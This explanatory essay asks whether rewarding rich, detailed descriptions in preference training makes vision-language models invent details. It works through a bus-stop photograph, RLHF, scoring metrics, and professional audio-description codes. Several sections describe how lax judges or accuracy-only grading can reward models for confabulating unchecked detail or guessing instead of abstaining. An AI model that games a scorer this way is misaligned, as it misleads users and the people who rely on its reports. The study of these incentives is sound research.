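# Does rewarding rich, detailed descriptions make AI models invent things?

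## What counts as embellishment, and how a scoring rule can pay for it

Language models, including vision-language models, which also take images as input, sometimes produce statements that the image, the source or the known facts do not support. Researchers call this *hallucination*. One suspected cause, among several, is the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model towards outputs that people, or other models standing in for people, judged to be better. Those judges often favour long, detailed and vivid text. If they reward detail without checking it, training may make unsupported detail more common.

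Whether rewarding detailed descriptions makes models invent things is mostly an empirical question. But "detail" covers several things that can vary separately, and we would learn little from an experiment that mixes them up. A single photograph is enough to show how they differ.

### Four descriptions of one photograph

Imagine a photograph of a woman at a bus stop, looking at her watch. She wears a red coat and has a grey bag on her shoulder. Behind her is an empty bench. The pavement is dry, and there is no bus in sight. Here are four descriptions of it:

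- Brief: "A woman at a bus stop looks at her watch."
- Longer, and all visible: "A woman in a red coat looks at her watch at a bus stop. She has a grey bag on her shoulder. Behind her is an empty bench, and the pavement is dry."
- Vivid, with no added fact: "At a bus stop, a woman drops her gaze to the face of her watch."
- Embellished: "A woman in a red coat looks at her watch at a bus stop, her bus late. Behind her is an empty bench, and the pavement is wet."

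An *observation* is a statement directly supported by what is visible or by the supplied source. The brief and the longer descriptions contain only observations. An *inference* draws on what is visible but goes beyond it. Statements about motives, moods and causes are usually inferences. "She is waiting for a bus" is a good inference, since most people at bus stops are doing that. "She is anxious" is also an inference, but with much less evidence. *Embellishment* is detail that is added to make a text richer but has no support in the image, the source or reliable knowledge.

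The late bus is a borderline case between a bad inference and an embellishment. A passenger glancing at a watch could be waiting for a late bus or could have arrived early, and nothing in the picture favours either explanation. The wet pavement is a clearer case because the picture contradicts it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes a similar distinction for objects in image captions. An "intrinsic" hallucination is an object that is wrong or definitely not there, while an "extrinsic" one is an object whose existence the image cannot confirm. If the same terms apply to claims in general, the wet pavement is intrinsic and the late bus is extrinsic.

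This affects how errors are counted. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training captioning models, includes a 160-image test set in which a claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. By that standard, the wet pavement is an error, but the late bus may well not count as one.

The same problem arises in written answers that don't involve a picture. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, distinguish claims that a supplied document does not support ("faithfulness hallucination") from claims that conflict with world knowledge ("factual hallucination"). An unsupported claim can still be true. If the woman's bus really was late that morning, the description would be true by luck, but its writer would still have had no grounds for it.

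*Confabulation* means stating invented detail as fact, with no sign of doubt. The word describes behaviour, not intent. "Her bus late" is confabulation if the describer made it up, whereas "Perhaps her bus is late" is a weak guess that the reader can recognise as a guess.

*Vividness* is evocative wording, and a writer can increase it without adding any factual claim. The vivid description above reports the same facts as the brief one. But a small change in wording can add a claim. Saying that the woman "glared" at her watch would add a claim about her mood, and saying that she "stole a glance" at it would imply that she didn't want to be noticed. In ordinary prose, evocative wording and extra claims tend to occur together, which makes it hard to study the effect of either alone.

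*Richness* is a general term for length, number of claims and vividness, none of which reliably measures how good an answer is. Wang and colleagues point out that filler inflates length and trivial facts inflate a count of claims. Even a count of supported claims treats central and peripheral information alike. They define richness more narrowly, as covering the information that a particular question calls for. This is usually called *coverage*, meaning how much of what matters in the image or question the text includes. Its counterpart is *faithfulness*, meaning how well the text's claims are supported.

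### From a comparison to a trained model

*Preference training* is any method that adjusts a model towards preferred outputs. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect human preferences between outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences.
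3. They let the language model generate outputs, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

In the second step a person typically sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The instruction or habit behind that choice is the *preference criterion*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to turn such choices into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the first answer wins with probability

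exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The third step raises the average score of the language model's outputs, minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this step. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data.

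Experiments on this subject repeatedly use two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each, and moves the model towards those that scored above the group's average. *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, samples eight captions per image.

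A comparison records which answer raters preferred, but not why. If they choose the embellished description of the bus stop over the brief one because they like the red coat and the bench, the invented detail about the late bus also enters the training data as part of the preferred answer. With enough varied comparisons, a reward model could learn to distinguish accurate details from invented ones, but only if raters reject invented details often enough in other comparisons for the model to learn the pattern. Direct scores have a similar weakness. *ClaimDiff-RL* notes that a higher overall score for a caption does not show whether the caption became better grounded in the image, less detailed or simply safer.

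Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as at best a proxy for the real objective. This creates a risk of over-optimization, where training keeps raising the proxy after it has stopped tracking what people wanted. He lists bias towards length among the known difficulties. He also describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Training that is good at changing style could change how vivid a description is without changing its facts, so evidence that it affects vividness is not evidence that it affects accuracy.

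### Measures of support and coverage

Most studies of long answers break a text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a checker can assess separately. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) give the standard measures concisely in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Let T be the number of claims in a text and S the number that the evidence supports.

- Precision: P = S/T, the share of claims that have support.
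- Recall at a budget K: R = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer.
- F1@K: the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or zero if no claim has support.

Precision measures faithfulness. Recall is a rough measure of coverage, since it counts supported claims without asking which ones matter.

The brief and the vivid descriptions each make three claims: there is a woman, she is at a bus stop, and she is looking at her watch. The longer description makes eight, if "a red coat" and "a grey bag on her shoulder" count as one claim each. A checker who counted colours separately would get ten, so T depends somewhat on the counting method. The embellished description also makes eight claims, six of them supported. The table gives the results for two budgets.

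| Description | T | S | Precision | Recall, K = 6 | F1@6 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Longer, all visible | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vivid, no added fact | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Embellished | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When K is six, the embellished description scores higher than the brief one, although a quarter of its claims are unsupported. When K is three, the brief one scores higher. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much detail a good description should have, and researchers do this in different ways. *VERISCORE* (2024), a scoring method that checks claims against web search results, sets K at the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the models under test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. *Learning to Reason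 for Factuality* (2025) drops K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports S directly. It objects that recall can exceed 1, but this does not apply where the formula has a cap. Its stronger objection is that a median taken over whatever models happen to be in the test is no real estimate of what a complete answer contains.

A true but irrelevant statement, such as one about the history of bus shelters, would also raise S without telling the reader anything about the woman. Amatya and colleagues found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. The choices of evidence source, K and judge model each affected the scores more than any training method in their comparison.

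F1@K does not in itself reward invention, but it can when the checker misses unsupported claims. Without the late bus and the wet pavement, the embellished description has six supported claims and a perfect score at K = 6. At K = 8, this six-claim version scores 0.86. The embellished version scores only 0.75 if the checker catches both inventions, but if the checker misses both, all eight claims count as supported and the score rises to 1.00.

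An older measure for images looks only at objects. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in two versions:

- CHAIRi: objects mentioned that are absent from the image, divided by all objects mentioned.
- CHAIRs: sentences that mention an absent object, divided by all sentences.

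By a hand count, the embellished description mentions seven objects (a woman, a coat, a watch, a bus stop, a bus, a bench and a pavement). Only the bus is absent from the picture, so CHAIRi is 1/7, or 0.14, and CHAIRs is 0.5 because one of the two sentences mentions the bus. The original measure covers a fixed list of 80 object types. Only the woman (as a person), the bench and the bus are on that list, so CHAIRi becomes 1/3, or 0.33. On either count, the wet pavement does not raise the score, because the picture contains a pavement and CHAIR does not check whether it is wet. A description can therefore have a low CHAIR score and still contain many invented attributes, moods and causes.

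Rohrbach and colleagues devised the measure because the captioning scores of the time did not reliably penalise invented objects. In one of their examples, a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone, one model's caption added a bench that was not there and another's did not. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which measures resemblance to captions written by people, and the caption without it scored 0.54. Developers also used CIDEr as a training target. For one captioning model, this raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Both figures rose for three of the five models that the researchers trained with and without CIDEr as the target.

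### More errors without a higher error rate

Longer texts contain more errors even when precision, the share of claims that are true, stays the same. Suppose each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A text of ten claims is then entirely true with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, and has 0.5 false claims on average. With thirty claims, the probability falls to 0.95³⁰, about 21%, and the average number of false claims rises to 1.5.

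Real errors are not independent. A describer who wrongly assumes it has been raining may add a wet pavement and then a dripping shelter. This clustering does not change the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them in fewer texts, so more texts would be entirely true than the calculation suggests.

Some studies score a whole answer as a failure if any sentence in it lacks support, which is how Wang and colleagues define grounding accuracy. Such a score tends to fall as answers get longer, even if each claim is as reliable as before. A study that reports more hallucinations in richer answers may therefore have found a higher *rate* of false claims or only a higher *total*. The total still matters to a reader, who meets three times as many false statements in the thirty-claim text. But a higher total isn't evidence that the pressure for richness made a model invent things unless the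 added claims are false more often than the ones already there.

A describer who starts with the obvious and continues on demand will run out of things that are easy to see. Whether it is worthwhile to continue then depends on the scoring rule.

### When an extra claim pays

A break-even rule, constructed here as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what the answer depends on. One more claim could be added to an existing text, and it is true with probability p. If the judge accepts the claim, it adds b to the score. If the claim is false, the judge catches it with probability d, and the score then drops by c. Leaving the claim out doesn't change the score.

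The claim earns b if it is true, and also if it is false and gets past the judge. The expected gain is therefore

p·b + (1 − p)(1 − d)·b − (1 − p)·d·c,

which simplifies to b − (1 − p)·d·(b + c). Adding the claim pays when

b > (1 − p)·d·(b + c).

Some values:

| Gain b | Penalty c | Chance of being caught d | The claim pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | p is above 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | p is above 0 |
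| 1 | 4 | 1 | p is above 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | p is above 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | p is above 0 |

When the gain and penalty are equal and the judge catches every false claim, a claim is worth adding only if it is more likely true than false. If the judge misses half of the false claims, this threshold disappears, and any claim with some chance of being true is worth adding. A heavier penalty restores a threshold. For example, with perfect checking and a penalty four times the gain, a claim is worth adding only if its probability of being true is above 0.8. In general, if the gain is b, the penalty is c, and the judge catches a share d of false claims, the threshold disappears once d falls to b/(b + c). Heavier penalties can therefore make up for patchy checking, but not for a complete lack of checking, because the judge then never applies the penalty.

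This rule treats the two inventions at the bus stop differently. The wet pavement is certainly false, so p is 0, and with b = c = 1 including it still raises the expected score if the judge overlooks it more than half the time. A judge who looked carefully at the picture would catch it. The picture can't show whether the bus is late, so a judge who penalises only what the image contradicts will always let that detail through, and it raises the score however improbable it is. A judge who requires details to be supported, not merely possible, would reject it. So, other things being equal, loose judging favours embellishment that nobody can check over embellishment that is visibly wrong. How often actual judges miss errors has to be measured.

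This arithmetic can matter even if the model never works through it, because training makes outputs that scored well more probable. If outputs with unsupported detail score well on average, unsupported detail becomes more common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states more generally that training shifts a model towards detailed fabrication when the reward favours verbosity and confidence over accuracy. This is a theoretical claim, not an experimental result, and it applies only to rewards of that kind.

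The rule simplifies by giving every claim the same value. Under F1@K, the recall part of the score stops rising once a text has K supported claims. The rule also doesn't penalize omissions. A reward that only penalizes unsupported claims and gives no credit for coverage can teach a model to say less, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained with one. Nor does the rule apply directly to vividness, because wording that adds no claim has no p and can't be marked false. A judge who gives extra credit for "drops her gaze" gives a model no immediate reason to invent a late bus. That credit could encourage invention only indirectly, for instance if evocative phrases and unsupported claims occur together in the texts that win.

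### The exam argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess, because the guess might be right. They prove that on any test that grades answers as right or wrong and never credits "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The result matters because many tests have this form. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" could score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

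In the break-even rule, such a test has b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1. The grader catches every error but deducts nothing for it, so answering raises the expected score whenever p is above 0. As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If c equals this deduction and detection is perfect, the break-even rule gives t as the value of p above which answering raises the expected score.

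OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two points. If each error loses a point, the order reverses, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scoring −51. Both scores are worse than the zero a model would get by never answering.

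In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four scores; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When each question came with a notice that an error would lose one point, the safeguard raised all four scores, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. With announced penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, every model scored below zero. All four answered questions they would have done better to skip, so announcing the penalty was not enough to make them suitably cautious.

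These results show how tests rank models, not whether training on a particular reward makes a model invent more. Kalai and colleagues also attribute some hallucination to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, like the birthday of an obscure person, follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text, and a model that has fitted the text well will still produce plausible wrong versions of them. They estimate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also note that later training, including RLHF and DPO, has reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions. Preference training therefore acts on a model that already invents things, and it can increase or reduce that tendency.

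Leaving a detail out of a picture description also differs from abstaining on an exam question. If a question has one right answer, abstaining gives the user nothing, which may reasonably annoy them. But a description of the woman at the stop can be complete without the late bus, so the only pressure to add the bus comes from a judge who rewards extra detail. Kalai and colleagues touch on this when they observe that bluffs tend to be specific, "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", and that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to an answer that omits dubious details. Their formal treatment of longer texts counts a biography with one falsehood as an error, just like a biography with ten, although they remark that degrees of hallucination would be more natural there. Under that kind of grading, a writer who had already made one mistake would have no reason to avoid more.

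## What professional describers are told about inference

Audio description is a spoken account of what is visible in a film, a play or an exhibition, made mainly for blind and partially sighted people. In film and television it usually has to fit between lines of dialogue, so describers constantly choose what to leave out. They also decide whether to report only what a picture shows or to add what it suggests. Organisations of blind people, public agencies, broadcasters and regulators have written codes to guide them. These codes deal separately with how much to describe, how to word it and which facts a describer may state, whereas a single rating of a caption combines all three.

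The codes record professional opinion more than research. The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009) gathers its material from existing guides, and acknowledges that those guides reflect many years of practice but generally do not come from scientific research. The codes are therefore good evidence of what experienced describers regard as going beyond the picture, but not of how often describers follow the rules.

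### "Describe what you see"

This is "rule #1" in the *Audio Description Tip Sheet*, a quick reference for people who describe educational videos, from the Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP) in the United States. DCMP's fuller guide, the *Description Key*, tells describers to report expressive gestures but not what they imply, such as an emotional state.

The American Council of the Blind phrases the same rule as "what you see is what you say", and applies it even to single adverbs. A describer who wants to write "nervously" should instead report what prompted the word, such as a woman twisting a napkin. Joel Snyder, who directed the Council's Audio Description Project, teaches describers to act as a "verbal camera lens", according to a University of Illinois summary of his training. The National Park Service's *Audio Description Core Concepts*, which covers films, photographs and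 exhibits in US national parks, asks for tangible, visible features and warns against personal impressions. The table gives some of the paired examples.

| Discouraged | Preferred | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "He is furious" | "He's clenching his fist" | American Council of the Blind; University of Illinois |
| "Erin is ecstatic" | "Erin smiles broadly" | National Park Service |
| "A frightening storm cloud" | "A dark storm cloud" | National Park Service |
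| Eve takes the apple "with a look of greedy guilt" | Eve takes it "with a quick jerk of the arm" | American Council of the Blind |

The National Park Service also discourages some phrases that aren't about emotion. It gives the example "Soldiers train in the sweltering hot desert" and asks how the describer knows that it is hot. Deserts often are, but the describer is relying on general knowledge and not on anything in the shot. The late bus got into the embellished description of the woman at the bus stop in the same way, because the describer added what usually goes with such a scene.

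### Why describers hold back

Their main reason is that listeners should do the interpreting. The American Council of the Blind wants listeners to form their own view from as objective an account as possible, and regards a describer's judgements as "unnecessary and unwanted". Bernd Benecke, whose work contributed to the guidelines of the German-language public broadcasters, makes the same argument. Jekat and Carrer, in *A Reception Study of Descriptive vs. Interpretative Audio Description*, cite his advice that a describer should avoid "she is beautiful" and instead mention the character's long shiny black hair and big brown eyes, so that listeners can decide for themselves whether she is beautiful.

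Describers also try not to tell a blind listener more than a sighted viewer knows. If a character appears in disguise, the American Council of the Blind has the describer call him "the man" until the rest of the audience finds out who he is. The *Recommendation of the Federal Communications Commission Disability Advisory Committee* (2020) states the general aim, which is to give blind viewers an experience comparable to that of sighted viewers.

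Honesty is another reason. In *Standard techniques in audio description*, a list he first proposed in 2001, the Canadian writer Joe Clark tells describers to write "nighttime" and not "that night" unless visible evidence proves it is the same night. He writes that a describer who does otherwise "essentially lies to the audience".

These reasons rule out different sentences. Suppose a film shows a red-faced man shouting with his fists clenched. If interpretation belongs to the listener, the describer should not call him furious, even though nobody watching would doubt it. If the only concern is honesty, "furious" is acceptable, because the describer has good evidence for it. So the American codes are stricter than a requirement to be accurate. A researcher who counted every breach as a hallucination would count many correct, well-supported inferences as errors.

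### Vivid wording and limited detail

Describers can follow this guidance and still write vividly. The American Council of the Blind calls description a literary art form, compares it to haiku, and asks for words that are "succinct", "vivid" and "imaginative". For example, someone moving along a pavement might "sashay", "stroll", "skip", "stumble" or "saunter". Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* (2023) recommends "he hobbles" over "he walks with difficulty" because the single verb is quicker and more vivid. The wording chapter of DCMP's *Description Key* asks for vivid language that suits the programme, but adjectives must not reflect a personal view. Snyder's training includes metaphor and simile, according to the University of Illinois's summary.

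A simile can mention something absent and still follow the rule about describing only what is there. The American Council of the Blind gives the example of describing the Washington Monument as being as tall as fifty elephants stacked on top of one another, instead of 555 feet tall. Listeners won't think there are elephants at the monument, and the comparison makes a factual claim only about height. That claim is reasonable, since 555 feet divided by fifty is about 11 feet, the height of a large elephant.

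The Council's advice for museums goes further. To convey the richness of a painted ceiling in Rome, one sample description has listeners imagine the sounds of a garden, with birds, fountains and children laughing. The ceiling makes no sound, but the word "imagine" marks the passage as a comparison. A caption that stated "children laugh nearby" would be equally vivid, but it would be confabulation because listeners would have no signal that the sound was imagined.

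Vivid verbs are harder to keep within the rule because many add a claim, as "glared" would at the bus stop. "Sashay" suggests that the walker wants people to look. The National Park Service warns against using "strolls" or "struts" for the sake of variety, and would have a describer repeat "walks" whenever that is the most accurate word. It also discourages "unnecessarily poetic language", preferring "a cloudless blue sky" to "an azure blue sky". The plainer phrase adds a fact, the absence of clouds. Describers do not all agree on how vivid a description should be, but none of these codes lets them invent a fact to make it more vivid.

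The codes are more restrictive about the amount of detail. The National Park Service tells describers not to report irrelevant features just because there is time for them, and gives the example of listing every flower in a bouquet when the subject is the room. Netflix warns against "over-describing". Britain's Independent Television Commission, then the regulator of commercial television, illustrates the problem in its guidance on standards for audio description (ITC, 2000) with a long inventory of a drawing room: floral wallpaper, French windows, a patio with lavender and oleander, a marble fireplace, a portrait, a pair of china spaniels. It then recommends a replacement: "A warm, book-lined, comfortably furnished drawing room in an 18th century country house."

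The replacement is much shorter but more interpretative. A viewer can see wallpaper and china spaniels, whereas "warm" and "comfortably furnished" are judgements about the effect of the room, and the date and type of house are inferences from its style or from the rest of the programme. Cutting a description can therefore raise the share of inference in it, because one general judgement replaces many visible details. A longer description need not contain more inference, and a describer with unlimited time could have kept the inventory.

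### Where describers may infer

Guidelines most often allow describers to infer when time is short. DCMP normally tells describers to report the visual signs of a flashback instead of using the word, but accepts "flashback" when there is no time for anything else. It also accepts that young children may need a direct explanation of what is happening. The American Council of the Blind gives an example of conveying a flashback without naming it, in which the lighting turns pale amber as George takes his childhood place at the family dinner table.

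ITC works through a case from the film *Hear My Song*, in which a boy waits in a hospital corridor. A full description would mention his brown hair, his freckles, his school uniform and the game he is playing, but the describer has six seconds. The recommended version leaves out all four details but keeps the words "flashback" and "aged six". Both are inferences, and they are kept because the listener learns more about the story from them than from the visible details.

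DCMP and the American Council of the Blind ask for "objective evidence" before a describer states how much time has passed. ITC is less strict and recommends phrases such as "That night" and "The next morning" as efficient ways to mark a change of scene. Clark calls "That night" a lie if the describer can't prove it.

Names and identities also depend on knowledge from outside the image. The National Park Service tells describers to name Abraham Lincoln and not make listeners guess from his features. Describers may give his age if they know it, and may identify a group in an old photograph as African American soldiers if that is known. It is less clear whether they should name a stream that soldiers are crossing, because a sighted audience may not know the name either. Ofcom replaced ITC as the regulator, and the 2021 version of its *Guidelines on the Provision of Television Access Services*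 confines description to what is visible on screen but makes an exception for London's Tower Bridge. Even if no caption identifies the bridge, calling it a turreted bridge over a city river would give blind viewers less information than sighted viewers get.

Netflix prefers describers not to name characters until the programme introduces them, but allows an earlier name if the character is part of popular culture or if timing or clarity requires it. It tells describers not to guess a character's racial, ethnic or gender identity. The American Council of the Blind similarly lets describers state a family relationship only once the film has revealed it, and considers it the film-maker's job to clarify any relationship the film leaves unclear.

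When the picture alone doesn't show who someone is, describers sometimes check with a reliable source. In an episode of the British police series *The Bill*, a woman gets out of a car outside the home of a missing woman. Naming her would help listeners, unless viewers were meant to wonder whether she was the missing woman. According to ITC, the production office confirmed that she was a regular character, and the description then gave her name and her job as Scene of the Crime Officer.

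The codes differ most on how to describe emotions. ITC notes that American describers leave the listener to work out what an expression means, and argues that this can fail in practice because the programme has moved on by the time the listener has interpreted "She purses her lips and narrows her eyes". It therefore prefers "She narrows her eyes suspiciously". Its guidance drew mostly on studies from 1992 to 1995, which included viewing sessions with two hundred people with visual impairments, but ITC claims only that British research "seems to indicate" that listeners appreciate such help.

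Clark takes a position between the two. He considers it equally defensible to report only a frown or, if the impatience is clearly visible, "an impatient frown". He always rules out motives, reasoning and other invisible states. His unacceptable examples include "Reassured, Mackenzie nods to Jack" and a sentence in which a reporter "is surprised by this rumour". In the second, the reporter's face could show surprise but not that the rumour caused it.

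### A working test

No one code sets out a complete procedure for deciding when to infer. But the rules and exceptions fit together reasonably well as a series of questions:

1. Does the image, another part of the work, or reliable outside knowledge support the claim?
2. Would an ordinary sighted viewer know it at this point?
3. Is there time to give the visible evidence and let the listener draw the conclusion?
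4. If the describer can't confirm the claim, is there a more general one that is certainly true?

Netflix asks describers to be as specific as possible, except about anything they can't confirm. If a chef is chopping something green that could be parsley, the describer should write "herbs".

When applied to the photograph of the woman at the bus stop, the questions separate claims that a simple ban on inference would treat alike. The claim that the bus is late fails the first question. "She is waiting for a bus" passes the first two, but the listener can already infer that from "a woman at a bus stop". If she were visibly frowning, Clark would permit "an anxious frown", whereas the American Council of the Blind would mention only the frown. If her grey bag could be leather or plastic, the describer can call it a grey bag.

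The third question matters much less for a still image with a written caption. A film describer may only have time to say "suspiciously", but a caption writer usually has room to describe the narrowed eyes. Most of the exceptions that describers allow for lack of time therefore don't apply to a model that can write several paragraphs.

Falling back on a general term is the habit that a preference for detail is most likely to weaken. "Parsley" is more specific and vivid than "herbs", so a judge who can't see which herb it is, or doesn't look, has good reason to prefer it.

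### What crowd workers do with similar rules

The people who write captions for AI training data get far shorter instructions. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe collecting captions for COCO, a large set of everyday photographs since used widely to train and test captioning models. They asked crowd workers to describe all the important parts of a scene and leave out unimportant details. They also told the workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future or what a person might say, and not to give people proper names. Each sentence had to have at least eight words.

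Most of this would be familiar to an audio describer, except the minimum length. "A woman looks at her watch" is six words, which is too short, so a worker would have to add something. Mentioning the bus stop would add enough words, and so would saying that the bus is late, although the rule about past and future events ought to exclude the late bus.

Rules of this kind do not stop people from inferring. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, examined another collection of captions by crowd workers, whose creators had expected the captions to keep to what the image alone could show. He found many in which workers had instead inferred people's jobs, relationships, goals or ethnicity. For a photograph of a bald man with crossed arms facing a young blonde woman, one worker gave roughly that description, while others described a boss criticising an employee.

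Van Miltenburg catalogues kinds and examples of unwarranted inferences, which shows that they occur in such captions but not how common they are. No reward model influenced the workers who wrote these captions, so a captioning model trained on their sentences can learn to state guesses as facts before any preference training begins. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a language model can acquire false statements in pretraining.

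### Can a description be objective?

Some writers on audio description think the American rule is impossible to follow. Udo and Fels argued in 2009 that no interpretation is objective. Veronika Hyks, a broadcaster whose work informed much of the ITC guidance, acknowledged in 2005 that description is inherently subjective, because people see and express things differently. Even the American Council of the Blind grants that nothing is purely objective, quoting Anaïs Nin on the same page as its rule about clenched fists. Netflix calls some subjectivity "unavoidable". An international standard on audio description, which CSA Group has published for Canada, includes guidance on the "subjective nature" of the work.

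Much of the argument concerns how describers select details. A describer with six seconds to speak may have to mention a boy's age and leave out his freckles, and that choice already reflects a view of what the scene is about. Word choice also takes judgment, such as deciding when a smile is broad. Arguably, lists of facial movements also misrepresent what sighted people see. A sighted viewer usually sees that a face looks suspicious without having to deduce it from narrowed eyes, so a listener told only about the eyes has to work out an expression that the rest of the audience recognizes immediately.

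Defenders of the rule can accept that every description involves choices and still maintain that "he clenches his fist" leaves more for the listener to decide than "he is furious". According to Jekat and Carrer, Mazur and Chmiel suggested in 2012 that describers and researchers should treat objective and subjective as ends of a continuum rather than as opposed categories. A continuum fits the examples better, because "smiles broadly", "an impatient frown", "suspiciously" and "reassured" go progressively further beyond what the camera recorded.

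However, the continuum measures how interpretative a statement is, not how well supported it is. "The pavement is wet" is plain and objective in style, but it is false of the bus-stop photograph. An interpretative statement such as "The man is furious" may be obviously right. Because perfect objectivity is impossible, it is reasonable to tolerate some interpretation, but this doesn't justify inventing objects, weather or events.

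Who makes the inference also matters. Jekat and Carrer note that two other writers, Fix and Fryer, consider interpretative description legitimate, and no longer subjective, when it comes from the film's own scriptwriter. The scriptwriter knows whether a character is meant to be suspicious. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee similarly leaves the final decision about a description to the programme's creators. An outside describer has weaker grounds for calling the character suspicious, and a model given only one frame has even weaker grounds.

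The dispute remains open in practice. Jekat and Carrer, who favour a more interpretative style, list the main public broadcasters of Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland as committed to the descriptive style. Britain has moved towards the interpretative style.

### What Ofcom changed

British practice was never as strict as the American codes. In its 2021 guidelines, Ofcom asked for a delivery that was "unobtrusive and impersonal", so that the describer's personality and views would not colour the programme. The phrase appeared in a paragraph about how to speak, though it has come to stand for the whole doctrine of neutral description. In the same paragraph, Ofcom asked describers to add emotion or excitement where the programme called for it. Elsewhere, it let them call a character "pretty" or "handsome" when this was relevant to the story, but warned against subjective adverbs.

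Ofcom proposed removing the phrase in July 2023 and confirmed the change on 15 April 2024 in *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024). Most respondents supported a style that varies with genre and audience, although Channel 4 and the BBC warned that making several versions for the same programme could be costly. Ofcom replied that it did not expect more than one version per programme.

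Ofcom's new *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services* allow broadcasters to choose a neutral style or "a more informal or subjective style", such as one with humour that reflects the programme. Describers may also make qualitative judgements where these convey meaning or a joke. Ofcom's example is a describer calling a shirt ugly because a blind listener would otherwise miss the joke. "Ugly" is an opinion, but it describes a shirt that is on the screen.

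Ofcom's new guidelines still call for accuracy, recommending descriptions that are "clear, accurate and easy to understand". The guidelines are not binding, but broadcasters are legally required to describe a quota of programmes. In the accompanying code, Ofcom now lists accuracy, comprehensibility and audibility among the factors it will consider when deciding whether a description is good enough to count towards the quota. Channel 4 objected that the quality of audio description is difficult to assess and partly subjective. Ofcom kept the list and said it would judge cases individually. Ofcom's *Television and on-demand programme services*, a report on provision during 2025, still refers to the April 2024 text as the regulator's best-practice guidelines.

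## What blind audiences prefer, and what they can check

When Ofcom allowed describers a more subjective style, it moved closer to what many blind and partially sighted listeners say they prefer. In experiments comparing plain and more interpretative descriptions of a film, listeners usually prefer the interpretative one or rate the two about equally. These results are only limited support for going beyond the picture, because most of the experiments measured how absorbing or moving listeners found the film, and few tested what they had come to believe about it. Studies of automatic captions and object recognition suggest that people who can't see a picture often fail to notice when a description of it is wrong.

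### Presence and emotion

Researchers on audio description often measure *presence*, the feeling of being inside a scene. In *Creative description* (2017), blind and visually impaired people heard two fragments of a naturalistic drama, with a standard, objective description and with a "creative" one. The creative script mentioned camera work and was openly subjective about the characters, their actions and the scenes most important to the plot. It increased presence for all participants, and people who had recently lost their sight were especially likely to find it natural.

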